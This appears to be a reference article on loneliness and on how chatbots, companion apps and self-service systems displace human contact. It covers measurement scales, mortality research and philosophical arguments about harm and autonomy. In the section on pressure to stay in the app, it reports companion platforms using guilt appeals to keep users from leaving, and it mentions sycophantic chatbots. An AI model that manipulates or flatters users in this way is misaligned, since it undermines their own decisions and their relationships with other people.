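# Social Isolation and the Replacement of Human Contact as Harms of Software Design

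## Social isolation, loneliness and the value of human contact

Software can leave people with less human contact in two ways. Some products offer company themselves, as when a chatbot acts as a friend or romantic partner. Others take over things people used to do for each other, such as answering a question or selling a train ticket. Critics regard the lost contact as a harm and hold the designers partly responsible for it. Defenders reply that many users had little company to lose, and that a machine that is always available may be much better than nobody. Both sides rely on claims, mostly from public health and psychology, about what isolation is, how to detect it and how badly it hurts people.

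Social isolation means having few relationships or little contact with other people, and an outsider could in principle measure it by counting those relationships and contacts. Loneliness is the distress of having less connection, or poorer connection, than one wants, and only the person who feels it can report it. The World Health Organization (WHO) makes the same distinction in *From loneliness to social connection* (2025), the report of its Commission on Social Connection. Chosen solitude, which differs from both, is time alone that a person wants.

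Isolation, loneliness and solitude can each occur without the other two. A retired surveyor who has outlived most of his friends and whose children live abroad might speak to almost nobody for weeks. If he did not choose this but is not troubled by it, he is isolated without being lonely. A student might eat with her four flatmates most evenings and still feel that none of them knows her, in which case she is lonely without being isolated. A translator who works all morning with her telephone off because she likes it that way, and then goes to choir practice, has solitude but is neither isolated nor lonely.

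Such people are not rare. Hilliard, Wootton and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating relationships between loneliness, social isolation and health*, found a correlation of only 0.13 between loneliness and isolation among about 400,000 British adults. Differences in isolation therefore explain less than 2 percent of the variation in loneliness, and a product could push the two in opposite directions. If an app eased the student's loneliness while she stopped eating with her flatmates, researchers who measured only loneliness would judge the app a success.

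Contact also differs by who it is with. Strong ties are close relationships, typically with family, partners and good friends. They are the main source of practical help, emotional support and information, which WHO calls the function of social connection. WHO's examples include having someone to call when the car breaks down and someone to talk to when sad. Weak ties are acquaintances and the strangers one meets in daily life, such as shop staff, neighbours and colleagues. Few people would ask a cashier for help in a crisis, but these small exchanges seem to have value in themselves. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, cite several studies that link even minimal interactions, such as greeting and thanking people, with better mood, a sense of belonging and satisfaction with life. Nearly every friendship also begins as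 a weak tie.

### Measuring loneliness and isolation

Two questionnaires recur in the research on software, and the results are hard to read without knowing what is in them.

The first is the loneliness scale from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). In the full version, people rate 20 items from 1 (never) to 4 (often), for a total between 20 and 80. *Prevalence and predictors of loneliness among university students* notes that the scale has no specific score at which a person counts as lonely, though the study itself used 60. A shorter version has eight items. *The neurocognitive impact of loneliness and social networks on social adaptation* lists all eight, including "I lack companionship", "I feel left out" and "People are around me but not with me". Two are positive, "I can find companionship when I want it" and "I am an outgoing person", and researchers reverse the scores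 on those before adding up the total. The total usually runs from 8 to 32, but some teams score the answers from 0 and get a range of 0 to 24, so raw scores from different papers may not be comparable. According to *Psychometric evaluation of the Perceived Parental Phubbing Scale (PPPS)*, scores on the short and full versions had a correlation of 0.91 in the original validation.

*How (Not) to Measure Loneliness*, a review of the eight most common loneliness scales, found that all eight contain items that do not capture loneliness itself, which is a gap between the relationships people have and those they want. For example, the item "I am an outgoing person" describes temperament, so an outgoing person with no friends gets a lower loneliness score for agreeing with it.

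AI companions also make the scores harder to interpret, because none of the eight statements specifies that companionship has to come from a human being. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night could truthfully report being able to find companionship when they want it, and their score would improve even if nothing had changed in their dealings with people. The score may accurately reflect how the person feels, but it is not evidence about their contact with other people.

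The second questionnaire, the six-item Lubben Social Network Scale, comes closer to counting a person's contacts. Respondents report how many relatives they see or hear from at least once a month, how many they could call on for help, and how many they could talk to about private matters, then answer the same three questions about friends. *Differences in Loneliness and Social Isolation among Community-Dwelling Older Adults* gives the scoring for each answer, from 0 points for "none" to 5 for "nine or more", so the total ranges from 0 to 30. A total below 12 indicates isolation. *Social factors and the prevalence of social isolation* explains that this corresponds to having, on average, fewer than two people available for each purpose. The threshold is based on redundancy, because a person with only one confidant could lose that support through a single death or quarrel.

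The Lubben scale has limitations that matter for studying software. It leaves out neighbours, colleagues and shop staff unless the respondent thinks of them as friends, so a town could replace every cashier with a machine without changing anyone's score. It also doesn't measure time spent together, so someone who used to spend ten hours a week with three friends and now spends one still has three friends on the scale. Four of the six questions are about closeness and support, so the scale measures a mixture of contact and something more like trust. Researchers also disagree on what to call the result. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, treated it as a measure of socialising, while Zhao and colleagues used it for social support and asked separately how many people their participants had met and how long they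 had spent with them. The second approach is better suited to finding out whether a product reduces people's contact with others.

### Effects on health

WHO estimates that about one in six people was lonely between 2014 and 2023. Among people aged 13 to 29, the rate was 17 to 21 percent, and it was highest among teenagers. In low-income countries, about 24 percent of people were lonely, roughly twice the rate in high-income countries. The data on social isolation are poorer, but WHO estimates that it affects up to a third of older adults and about a quarter of adolescents.

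WHO's *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025), the news release that accompanied the report, links loneliness to more than 871,000 deaths a year, or about 100 an hour. This is the most quoted number. The research supports only a link, so the plain-language summary overstates the finding in one passage that describes loneliness as "leading to" those deaths.

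Most of that research consists of cohort studies, in which researchers ask people about their social lives and then record who dies over the following years. *Loneliness, social isolation, and living alone* (Nakou, Dragioti and colleagues, 2025) pooled 86 such studies of older adults. It reported the results as hazard ratios, which compare death rates during the follow-up. A ratio of 1.35 means that isolated people died at 1.35 times the rate of people who were not isolated.

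| Condition | Studies of death from any cause | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) | Likely range for a new study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social isolation | 37 | 1.35 (1.27–1.43) | 0.94–1.94 |
| Living alone | 17 | 1.21 (1.13–1.30) | 0.92–1.59 |
| Loneliness | 52 | 1.14 (1.10–1.18) | 0.89–1.46 |

Other work gives similar numbers. A 2023 meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues, which *Loneliness without an epidemic* summarises, covered 90 cohorts and 2.2 million people and found mortality ratios of 1.32 for isolation and 1.14 for loneliness. The pattern is not limited to old age. Løvsletten and Brenn (2024), in *Social isolation and loneliness and their association with all-cause mortality*, followed nearly 18,000 Norwegians, aged 25 to 69 at the start, for almost three decades. The most isolated women died at 1.37 times the rate of the least isolated, and the most isolated men at 1.41 times.

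The true associations are probably somewhat weaker than the headline ratios. Nakou and colleagues found statistical signs of publication bias for both isolation and loneliness, so studies with striking results may have been more likely to be published. Lower-quality studies of isolation gave a ratio of 1.81, compared with 1.31 for higher-quality ones. For loneliness, the ratio dropped to 1.08 in studies that accounted for cognitive function. Every range in the last column of the table includes 1, so there may be no association in some populations.

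The direction of cause is harder to establish. Ill people go out less and lose touch with friends, so illness can cause isolation as well as result from it, and poverty can cause both. Hilliard and colleagues tried to address this by checking whether three methods with different weaknesses agreed. They ran ordinary statistical comparisons adjusted for background, compared siblings to remove the influence of whatever a family has in common, and used Mendelian randomisation, which uses genetic variants associated with loneliness or isolation as stand-ins for the condition itself. People carry their variants from conception, so a later illness cannot have caused them. The weakness of this last method is that genes that predispose someone to loneliness may also affect health in other ways.

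The three methods largely agreed on mental health. Loneliness appeared to raise the risk of depression, self-harm and attempted suicide, and to lower happiness and the sense of meaning in life. Isolation also appeared to lower happiness and meaning, but the evidence that it raises the risk of depression was inconsistent. When the genetic analysis included both conditions, the effect of isolation on happiness faded, possibly because isolation makes people unhappy by making them lonely. Depression also increased loneliness, so each may worsen the other.

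The methods did not agree on heart disease, stroke or diabetes. The genetic estimates for death were too imprecise to be conclusive, though the ordinary and sibling comparisons showed higher death rates among lonely and isolated people. So there is good evidence that loneliness damages mental health, and reasonable evidence that isolation makes people less happy. The evidence that either one shortens life is suggestive, but it falls well short of showing that a product kills people by isolating them.

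The people in these studies were also much older than teenagers, who are the subject of much of the worry about software. The volunteers in the British data were 56 on average, and the studies in the main meta-analysis were of older adults.

### The software, and who uses it for company

Five kinds of product matter here. AI companions are chatbots or robots that people design or use for company, friendship or romance. AI assistants are general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, that people use mainly for information, advice and work. Social media are services such as Instagram and TikTok, where people follow, watch and message one another. Self-service systems, such as supermarket self-checkouts and automated telephone lines, let customers do alone what they once did with staff. Care robots help look after people, often older people, by lifting, reminding, monitoring or entertaining them.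 None of these is harmful by definition, and WHO mentions robot companions and chatbots among possible remedies for loneliness.

Whether an AI is a companion or an assistant depends more on the user than on the product. A survey by the polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, covering more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, found that 33 percent had used AI as a companion. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that 68 percent had asked it for advice and 82 percent had used it to look things up. *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (Crossmap News, 2026) describes a second survey, by the Christian youth organisation Young Life, in which more than a third of adolescents and young adults in 11 countries said they had an AI companion. Most of those said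 they would find it easier to open up to the AI than to some friends or family members.

Social use looks less common in records of what people type. In an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, which Zhao and colleagues cite, relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9 percent of messages. Among the 625 regular ChatGPT users in Zhao's own study, such topics made up 3.2 percent of conversations, yet only about a fifth of the users said they had never used AI for social purposes. Using a chatbot for company is therefore common, but it is a small part of what most people do with it.

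About 93 percent of the young people in the Gallup survey had at least one strong in-person friendship, and those who did felt lonely less often. The quality of online-only friendships made no comparable difference. Ratings of AI friendships varied widely by country. Almost half of the Australians who had AI friends rated the relationship as high in quality, compared with 12 percent of those in Poland.

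People who used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who did not. The researchers could not tell whether people turned to AI because they were lonely, whether using it affected their social lives, or whether something else explained both the loneliness and the AI use. Young people with online-only friends were also more likely to use AI for company, but the survey could not show whether they did so in addition to human relationships or instead of them.

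## What it means for software to substitute for people

Substitution occurs when software fills a role that another person would otherwise have filled. Displacement is the fall in human contact compared with what would have happened without the software. They often occur together, but either can occur alone. If a commuter buys her ticket from a machine instead of a clerk and spends the minute she saves chatting to another passenger, the machine has substituted for the clerk without reducing her human contact. If a man stays at home watching short videos instead of playing cards with his friends, he loses three hours of company, even though the videos don't fill his friends' role.

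Both definitions compare what happened with what would have happened without the software. Nobody can observe the evening the man would have had without the videos, so a claim that software displaced contact has to rest on an experiment or an estimate. Seeing someone confide in a chatbot is not enough, because she might otherwise have confided in her mother, written in a diary or gone to bed.

### Four routes to less contact

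Software can reduce contact by taking up time, taking over a role, removing an errand or easing the wish for company. One product may do several of these, but they call for different remedies. A daily time limit might help a man who watches videos instead of seeing people, but it would not help a town whose last bank counter has closed.

The most familiar way software can substitute for people is by taking up time they would have spent together. Nie, Hillygus and Erbring (2008), in *Internet Use, Interpersonal Relations, and Sociability*, call this a "displacement" or "hydraulic" theory, in which time online competes with time spent face to face. An hour on a phone has to come out of something else, but that may be television or sleep. People also use phones while sitting with friends, which reduces their attention but not their minutes of contact. Röhlke (2025), in *Does mobile phone use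 in early adolescence displace enrichment, physical activity*, notes that researchers often treat time displacement as a key way in which phones harm young adolescents' development, but that robust evidence for it is lacking.

Software that takes over a person's role can reduce human contact even when using it takes almost no time. The time-use researcher Jonathan Gershuny (2002), in *Web-use and Net-nerds*, explains the underlying idea, functional equivalence, with the example of a sandwich. A woman could grow wheat, mill it, bake the bread and make the sandwich, or buy one in a café. The experiences differ, but both satisfy roughly the same want, so one can replace the other. Similarly, someone can find a building by asking a stranger or using a map app.

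In *Digitally connected, socially disconnected*, Kushlev, Proulx and Dunn (2017) sent Canadian students to find an unfamiliar building on campus and randomly assigned them to use their phones or leave them behind. In both studies, with 92 and 182 students, more than 80 percent of the phone users spoke to nobody on the way, compared with fewer than 10 percent of the others. Phone users found the task easier, and in the larger study they took about 12 minutes instead of 16. They also felt less connected to other people, by 0.43 standard deviations (a measure of how much scores vary within a group) across the two studies. Their mood was still slightly better, apparently because the ease of the task outweighed the lost connection. A separate group of 102 people, who only read about the task, expected to feel equally connected with or without a phone, so people may not notice this effect when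 they choose the phone. The researchers measured feelings only straight after a single walk, so the studies don't show a change in anyone's social life.

Some contact between people is a by-product of getting something done. Zhao and colleagues distinguish AI that replaces the person a user would have asked from AI that takes over a task that would have involved other people incidentally. Kushlev and colleagues give the example of a feature Starbucks added to its app in 2016 that lets customers order without queuing. Few people go to a coffee shop to see the barista, but they had to speak to one to order, and customers who order through the app no longer have that exchange.

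In *The Difference Between Things and Devices*, the philosopher Albert Borgmann (1984) describes a general pattern behind such losses, which he calls the device paradigm. A thing, in his sense, comes with the activity and company around it. A wood stove warmed the house, but it also gave the family a place to gather and each member a job. The father cut the firewood, the children kept the firebox full and the mother built the fire. A device supplies a single good, which Borgmann calls its commodity, and hides the machinery that produces it. Central heating supplies warmth without the shared work or the gathering place. The warmth is "instantaneous, ubiquitous, safe, and easy", and nobody has to deal with anybody else to get it, which Borgmann calls "social disburdenment".

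In the students' case, directions are the commodity, and conversation with a stranger is part of what disappears. AI companions go further by making company itself the commodity, available on demand and without another person's moods or needs. Borgmann's account helps explain how people can give up contact without deciding to. They choose the warmth or the coffee, and they lose the company that came with the chore. But the account does not show that they were better off before. Borgmann accepts that people often found what came with the commodity a burden. One of his examples of a social burden is the feudal lord and lady who had to reckon with their servants' moods, and the servants might not have missed that contact either.

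Finally, software might ease the wish for company, so that people seek less of it. Psychologists call using a temporary stand-in for company "social snacking". It can help someone cope until they next have company, but it can also make them want company less. In *Social snacking with a virtual agent*, Krämer, Lucas and colleagues (2018) had 79 people interact with a computer-generated character that either responded with socially appropriate nonverbal behaviour or did not. Responsiveness made no overall difference to how connected people felt to the character. But among people with a high need to belong, those who met the responsive version were less willing to take part in social activities afterwards. In *Products as Pals*, Mourey, Olson and Yoon (2017) found in four experiments that products designed to seem alive partly satisfied the social needs of people who felt left out.

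After a decade of work on "social surrogates", Gabriel, Valenti and Young (2016) take a more reassuring view in *Social Surrogates, Social Motivations, and Everyday Activities*. They think that surrogates supplement relationships and do not replace them, and they have become uneasy about the word "surrogate". The term covers the worlds of favourite stories, reminders of real people such as photographs and comfort food, and one-sided bonds with celebrities or fictional characters. Their evidence includes an experiment in which recalling a conflict with someone close lowered people's mood and self-esteem. The drop disappeared in those who then wrote about a favourite television programme, but not in those who wrote about watching whatever was on. People with strong bonds to characters also tend to be extraverted and empathetic, not chronically lonely.

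These results conflict less than they appear to. Krämer's team measured willingness immediately after one encounter, in part of a small sample, and the surrogate research relies heavily on short laboratory tasks and personality questionnaires. None of this work tracked how much time people later spent with others. The reassuring results on television also may not apply to chatbots. *When do real-world rejections motivate people to seek out symbolic social bonds* (2025) defines such bonds as one-sided and directed at targets that do not interact, whereas an AI companion replies.

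A person might also stop seeking company for other reasons. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) mentions avoidance of human unpredictability. He also proposes, as a prediction for researchers to test, that some users may give an apparently needy AI the care they would have given to people. Other people may also begin to seem less satisfying than AI. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), chatbots that flattered and agreed with users reduced users' satisfaction with their social interactions. A narrower gap between how well understood users felt by other people and by the AI accounted for about 41 percent of that effect.

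### The displacement rate

A simple ratio gives the contact lost per minute of use:

**Displacement rate = (contact without the software − contact with it) ÷ time spent on the software**

Suppose an hour on a companion app replaces 12 minutes with people, 30 minutes of television and 18 minutes of sleep. The user loses 0.2 minutes with people for each minute on the app (12 ÷ 60). The television and sleep do not affect this rate, although the lost sleep may well matter more to her than some of the lost conversation. *What Are We Not Doing When We're Online* used American time diaries from 2003 to 2011 and found 0.05 fewer minutes of offline socialising for each minute of online leisure, though this is only a correlation.

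The ratio is a poor measure of lost contact when software is quick to use. A worker who spent one minute typing a question into a chatbot instead of ten minutes talking to a colleague would have a rate of 10, fifty times the rate for the companion app, but would have lost less contact than the app's user. If a faster model halved the time the worker spent, the rate would double but the loss would stay the same.

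| Invented case | Time on software | Change in contact | Displacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening on a companion app | 60 minutes | −12 minutes | 0.2 |
| Chatbot query instead of asking a colleague | 1 minute | −10 minutes | 10 |
| Video call instead of watching television alone | 60 minutes | +60 minutes | −1 |

Anyone comparing products needs to know both the total minutes of human contact lost and the rate, meaning the minutes lost per minute of use. Software that only takes up time can hardly displace more than one minute of contact per minute of use, so a rate well above 1 suggests that the software has taken over a role, removed an errand or reduced the user's wish for company. Neither figure accounts for who the contact was with, so ten minutes with a cashier counts the same as ten minutes with a sister.

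### Whether people spend saved time with each other

The worker in the table also finished nine minutes sooner. According to the time-saving hypothesis, people spend some of the time they save with each other, so efficient software could increase contact overall. Gershuny's example is online shopping, which could cut time spent travelling and in shops and leave more for other things people want. He adds that when a technology makes something easier, people may want more of it. New web users in his British diary study did go out more.

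Contact rises only if people spend enough of the saved time with others to more than make up for any contact that the old way of doing the task involved. This condition is demanding because American adults spent only about 13 percent of their leisure time socialising, according to official figures for 2003 to 2014 cited by Gabriel and colleagues. If people used a saved hour like an average hour of leisure, they would spend about eight minutes of it socialising.

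More recent evidence on saved time is suggestive at best. In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) analysed browsing on home computers in more than 200,000 American households. They estimate that adopting ChatGPT raised the share of browsing time spent on leisure by about 30 percentage points, while time on productive tasks stayed the same. People seem to have spent the saved time online, but the data did not cover phones or anything people did offline. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) found that the share of working time AI users spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points, but this could include talking with colleagues or scrolling alone.

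Giving up software also frees time, which people do not necessarily spend with others either. When Hall, Johnson and Ross had participants give up social media, they spent the time mainly on browsing, work, childcare and housework, and only childcare necessarily involves another person. The deactivation experiment by Zhao and colleagues is harder to explain with the time-saving hypothesis, because participants who gave up AI assistants saw more people in person.

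### Effects that resemble substitution

Some software adds to a person's social life or lets people reach each other. A woman who talks to a chatbot after her friends have gone to bed is supplementing their company, provided she still sees them as often. A video call counts as human contact even though it takes place through software. If the call replaces a visit of the same length, total contact is unchanged but in-person contact has fallen, and a careful study would report both.

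Software can appear to displace human contact, even when it doesn't, if people who are already isolated are more likely to use it. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that people with smaller social networks were slightly more likely to use chatbots for companionship, though not to use them more intensively overall. In a survey comparing companion users with everyone else, the users would therefore appear more isolated even if the chatbots had no effect. Gershuny made the same objection to early claims about the internet and argued that researchers should follow the same people before and after they start using it.

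Exclusion is a different harm again, in which people cannot get a service because they cannot use the system that provides it. Older and poorer households in the study by Blank and colleagues were slower to adopt ChatGPT, and similar gaps matter more when a bank or clinic offers no alternative. An excluded person might even gain contact. A widower who cannot use his bank's app and has to ask a neighbour for help every Friday sees more of the neighbour but loses some independence and privacy.

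Software can also urge a user to withdraw from others, for instance by telling him that his friends do not understand him. This advice may displace human contact, but the user may also ignore it, and a companion that never gives such advice may still displace a great deal of contact. Pressure to stay in the app falls between urging withdrawal and displacing contact. De Freitas describes an audit in which all five companion platforms examined used emotional manipulation, such as appeals to guilt, when users tried to leave. The appeals prolonged use, but whether they reduced contact depends on what the users were leaving to do.

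### Hard cases

A housebound woman with no visitors might talk to companion software for two hours a day. If nobody would otherwise have talked to her during those hours, the software is not substituting for anyone. It can become a substitute if other people respond to it. Her nephew might stop telephoning because he thinks she has company now, or the council might cancel a plan to send a volunteer. The comparison therefore has to include what those people would have done without the software. Looking only at her habits before she started using it would miss the loss of the volunteer's visits, because they had not yet begun.

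De Freitas cites a survey of 1,060 American teenagers in which 18 percent had used AI companions to practise social interactions. A shy teenager might, for example, rehearse asking a classmate to the cinema. If the rehearsal leads to the real conversation, the software has increased his contact with people, perhaps by far more than the half hour he spent practising. If he rehearses every night and never asks, it may have become a comfortable way to avoid asking. Both cases look the same on a single evening, so a study would have to follow him for months to distinguish them. Even if he does ask, the software may have replaced some human contact if he would otherwise have practised with his older sister.

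The clearest case of substitution is a worker who asks a chatbot instead of a colleague, provided she would otherwise have asked the colleague and not searched the manual. The effect may extend beyond that one question. In *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) had 248 office and other knowledge workers imagine doing various tasks with or without AI, then asked how likely they would be to seek help from colleagues. They were less inclined to seek help after working with AI, especially for brainstorming. In the AI scenarios, they were more inclined to ask when colleagues could see the AI being used. These are stated intentions, and actual behaviour may differ.

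It is also unclear how much the worker has lost. Chow and colleagues point out that constant requests for help can exhaust the people who receive them, so her colleague may be glad of an uninterrupted morning. But they also note that routine requests are one way colleagues build a relationship. Ten minutes with him might have covered only the spreadsheet, or she might also have learned that he was leaving.

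## The argument that lost contact is a harm done by design

A man who takes up the piano may see less of his friends, but nobody blames the piano maker. Showing that software displaces human contact is therefore only the start of a complaint against its designers. The full argument has five premises:

1. Users have less human contact than they otherwise would.
2. The software does not supply what that contact gave them.
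3. Someone is therefore worse off, or goes without something that others owe them.
4. A feature of the design brought this about.
5. A workable alternative design would have avoided it.

Premise 1 is empirical. Zhao and colleagues tested it by having people give up AI assistants, and some participants reported asking other people for help they would otherwise have got from AI. Premise 4 is also mostly empirical, although blame depends partly on what the designers intended or could have foreseen. Experiments can show what an alternative design would do, but calling it "workable" in premise 5 requires judging how much cost or lost benefit is acceptable.

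The main moral disagreements are about premises 2 and 3. Someone who accepts only the first three premises may have good reason to want more lunch clubs or longer care visits, but does not yet have a complaint against a designer.

### Whether a simulated relationship can replace a real one

Sparrow and Sparrow (2006) give a well-known defence of premise 2 in *In the hands of machines?*. They argue that robots cannot provide the care and companionship older people need, and that it is wrong to put robots in roles that require both.

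Part of their argument concerns reciprocity. Friends have needs of their own, so they make unpredictable and often inconvenient demands, and the Sparrows think these demands are essential to what makes relationships rewarding. They regard something entirely under our control as a thing, not a potential friend. This creates a dilemma for designers. Some robot pets of the time sulked when their owners neglected them, which made them more engaging, but a main selling point of robot pets was that they were less demanding than real ones.

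AI companions can now imitate needs much more convincingly. De Freitas quotes one that told a departing user, "I exist solely for you, remember?" If the companion feels nothing, the user takes on the burden of a needy friend without helping anyone. Muldoon and Parke (2025) similarly argue in *Cruel companionship* that these products promise intimacy but their design rules out a genuinely reciprocal relationship.

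The Sparrows also object to deception. They argue that people who feel cared for by a robot usually do so because they believe, perhaps unconsciously, that it has feelings it lacks. Most people want to be loved, not just to believe they are. The Sparrows compare this to Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that gives people a convincing illusion of a better life. They say most of us would refuse to trade our lives for the machine because we want the world to be a certain way, not just our experience of it. On this view, a robot carer can harm someone even if it makes them happier.

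The opposing view is that feeling heard is itself the benefit. De Freitas reports that this feeling is the main reason AI companions relieve loneliness in the short term. If a user is less distressed after a conversation, the improvement is real whether or not the software understood her.

Many users also know that they are talking to software. The Sparrows try to cover such cases by counting unconscious reactions as delusion, but this seems too broad, since people cry at films without anyone having wronged them. The Sparrows accept that someone might enjoy a robot without illusions, and compare this to having an interesting view from a window. That comparison was fair for the robots of 2006, none of which, in their opinion, could hold a normal adult's interest for more than a few hours, but it is a poor one for a chatbot that can discuss a user's marriage.

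Cox, Cheong and Ooi (2023), in *The use of deception in dementia-care robots*, note that human carers also often need misdirection or white lies to care for people with dementia. Deception alone therefore can't rule out a robot. But a nurse who tells a white lie may still care about the patient, whereas the Sparrows worry that a robot misleads patients into thinking it cares about them.

Premise 2 is easier to judge if we separate the things that contact provides, which include feeling heard, practical help, being needed, meeting other people and having one's wishes taken seriously. The Sparrows illustrate the last of these with a care-home resident who tells a cleaner how she wants her room arranged. A robot could arrange the room equally well, but she would not experience another person respecting her wishes. Software can make people feel heard and give some practical help, but it does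 much less to supply the rest, so premise 2 is at least partly true of most human contact. How much that matters depends on what a particular user was getting from people.

### The problem of the baseline

On the comparative account of harm, an event harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. Applying this to software requires a view of what makes a life go well and an estimate of what would otherwise have happened.

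If only happiness matters, a contented user has not been harmed. If what matters is getting what one wants, whether she has been harmed depends on whether she wanted to have friends or to feel less alone. A third view is that friendship is good for people even if they don't miss it. Sparrow (2015), in *Robots in aged care*, relies on objective goods of this kind to argue that a future in which robots provide all the care for very old people would be a dystopia, however happy those people were. This view supports premise 3 most strongly, but critics who hold it must tell some contented users that they are wrong about their own lives.

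The baseline is just as contentious. Defenders of AI companions tend to compare them with having no company, while critics tend to compare them with a friend. Under the comparative account, neither side can choose the baseline, which is whatever would have happened to the particular user without the software. The same product could therefore harm a woman who would have phoned her sister and help a man who would have sat alone. But "without the software" can still mean several things.

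| The user's life compared with | What the comparison can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Using a rival companion | Whether this product is worse than its competitors | Finds no harm if every product is equally bad |
| Using no companion software | Whether this kind of product leaves the user worse off | Takes the user's existing isolation for granted |
| Using a better-designed companion | Whether the designers' choices cost the user something | Requires an alternative that may not exist yet |
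| Having the human company that others could provide | Whether society is failing the user | May be a complaint against a council or family, not a designer |

Sparrow and Sparrow warn against taking isolation for granted. They say researchers should not ask older people whether they would prefer robot carers to no carers, because the question leaves out other options, such as more expensive human care, shorter visits from human carers and a change in public spending. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) makes a related point about users whose loneliness comes from circumstances such as stigma, remoteness, disability or insecure working hours.

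A company that sells a chatbot to a man in a remote village is not responsible for the village's lack of a bus, but it might share responsibility if it persuaded the council that the chatbot meant he no longer needed one. The second and third comparisons in the table are the most useful for judging designers, while the fourth matters more for deciding what governments should do about loneliness.

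### Brownlee's right against social deprivation

Someone can go without what others owe them even if nothing has recently made them worse off. A prisoner in his tenth year of solitary confinement may be no worse off than in his ninth, but he can still complain about the lack of company. The second half of premise 3 covers cases like his.

In *A Human Right Against Social Deprivation*, the philosopher Kimberley Brownlee (2013) argues that people have a human right to a minimum of contact with others. She defines social deprivation as going a long time without even minimal opportunities for decent contact with other people and for inclusion. She reasons that people have a right to the conditions they need for a minimally decent life, and that without adequate contact they cannot develop or keep the mental, physical and social abilities such a life requires.

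Brownlee calls this a basic right because people need it to enjoy their other rights. Someone whose mind has deteriorated in isolation may be unable to make much use of a vote, for example. She also considers contact, unlike money, valuable in itself. The right includes a claim to assistance, so people who cannot find company for themselves are entitled to have others provide it. It does not rule out all isolation, since people such as nuns and astronauts can reasonably choose it. In a footnote she observes that technology now allows people to meet many of their basic needs, such as food and shelter, without adequate social contact.

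Some of her evidence comes from extreme cases, such as children in institutions and prisoners in solitary confinement, and she accepts that other features of prison may explain part of the damage. Such evidence supports a right to some minimum of company, but not to as much company as one used to have. An office worker who talks less to colleagues but goes home to a family is well above any plausible minimum. A care-home resident whose only regular company is carers and cleaners might fall below it if robots replaced them.

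Philosophers also disagree about what the minimum should contain. In *A Right to Opportunities for Meaningful Relationships*, Couto distinguishes a right that protects basic social interaction from one that protects meaningful relationships. A brisk daily visit from a carer might satisfy the first but not the second.

A chatbot cannot satisfy a right to human contact, but it might weaken one argument for that right. Brownlee draws on research that links ill health to perceived isolation, and software could make people feel less isolated. This would not affect her claim that contact is valuable in itself.

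It is also unclear what the right requires of software companies. Brownlee argues that everyone should care whether isolated people get enough contact, but that only particular people and institutions have a duty to provide it. A care home is an obvious example. It is less clear that a chatbot company has this duty, though it could still do wrong by helping to cut off the contact someone already has.

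### Autonomy and paternalism

The obvious objection is that adults should be free to choose their own company. If a woman may live alone and read novels every evening, surely she may talk to a chatbot instead. Calling her choice a harm seems paternalistic, because it puts someone else's idea of a good life above hers. She may also have good reasons to prefer software if her only regular visitor is a brother who belittles her. Brownlee herself counts a social life dominated by cruel or degrading treatment as a form of deprivation.

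One reply is that a choice may not be very free if the alternatives are bad. Brownlee takes this point from the political theorist Brian Barry, who was sceptical of supposedly voluntary withdrawal from a hostile society. This is a good reason to give people better options, but a weak reason to restrict companions, because taking away the chatbot would leave the woman with only her brother.

Another reply is that people may never have made the choice that the objection attributes to them. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 439 users of the companion service Character.AI twice, about a year apart. Those who used chatbots more intensively at the start later used them more for companionship and told them more about themselves, even when the analysis accounted for earlier levels of both. Someone who signs up for entertainment has not decided to give up her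 friends. But many hobbies also grow gradually, and few people think that this alone justifies taking them away. Telling users about the risk, or letting them set limits in advance, would be easier to defend.

The autonomy objection is much weaker when a product manipulates people. Guilt appeals made when users try to leave are meant to keep them talking after they have decided to stop, so removing these appeals protects users' decisions. This reply does not apply to a companion that people enjoy and are free to leave.

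Sparrow and Sparrow propose judging the use of robots in aged care by the informed wishes of older people. They suggest deliberative polling, in which a representative group considers an issue at length, questions experts (including critics of the technology), and then votes. They expect such a poll to reject most uses of robots in aged care, though they acknowledge that older people in one robot trial were enthusiastic. A poll is a sensible way to decide what a care system should buy, but it does not justify stopping one person from using a companion at home.

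### Harms to other people

The autonomy objection applies only to what users give up for themselves. Zhang and colleagues point out that when users turn their attention from partners, family and friends to an AI companion, those people lose company and support too. In *Being Sure of Each Other* (2020), Brownlee argues for a right to the resources to sustain other people, as well as a right to receive contact. An AI companion could comfort a user completely and still leave him with nobody to look after and his friends without his help.

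Losing a friend's company is not always a wrong. People drift apart, marry and move away, and an adult generally has no right to a friend's time. These losses count toward a product's total effect, but they don't show that the user has treated anyone badly. The case is different when the user has a duty of care, as when a parent neglects a child.

Some losses result from many people's choices rather than any one person's. Suppose a bridge club has 16 members and needs 12 to pay for its hall. Six members start spending their evenings with AI companions and stop coming, so the club closes and the other ten lose their games. If one of the six had stayed, the club would still have had only 11 members. Under the comparative account, then, no single user caused the closure, but the software did if the companions were the reason all six left, because the club would have survived without it.

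Casual contact can decline in the same way. One customer who stops chatting to a cashier makes almost no difference, but if enough customers stop, the shop might replace the cashier with a machine, and people who never wanted one would lose the exchange too. Zhang and colleagues connect displacement with Robert Putnam's argument that taking part in social life sustains networks, reciprocity and trust. They suggest that a widespread shift towards AI companionship could weaken all three. In *Human–AI interactions reshape the self and our social networks*, Teixeira, Shergill and Laban (2026) add that habits people learn from chatbots may spread to others through ordinary conversation. Both are hypotheses about whole communities, so surveys of individual users cannot confirm them.

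### Whether companions could deepen inequality

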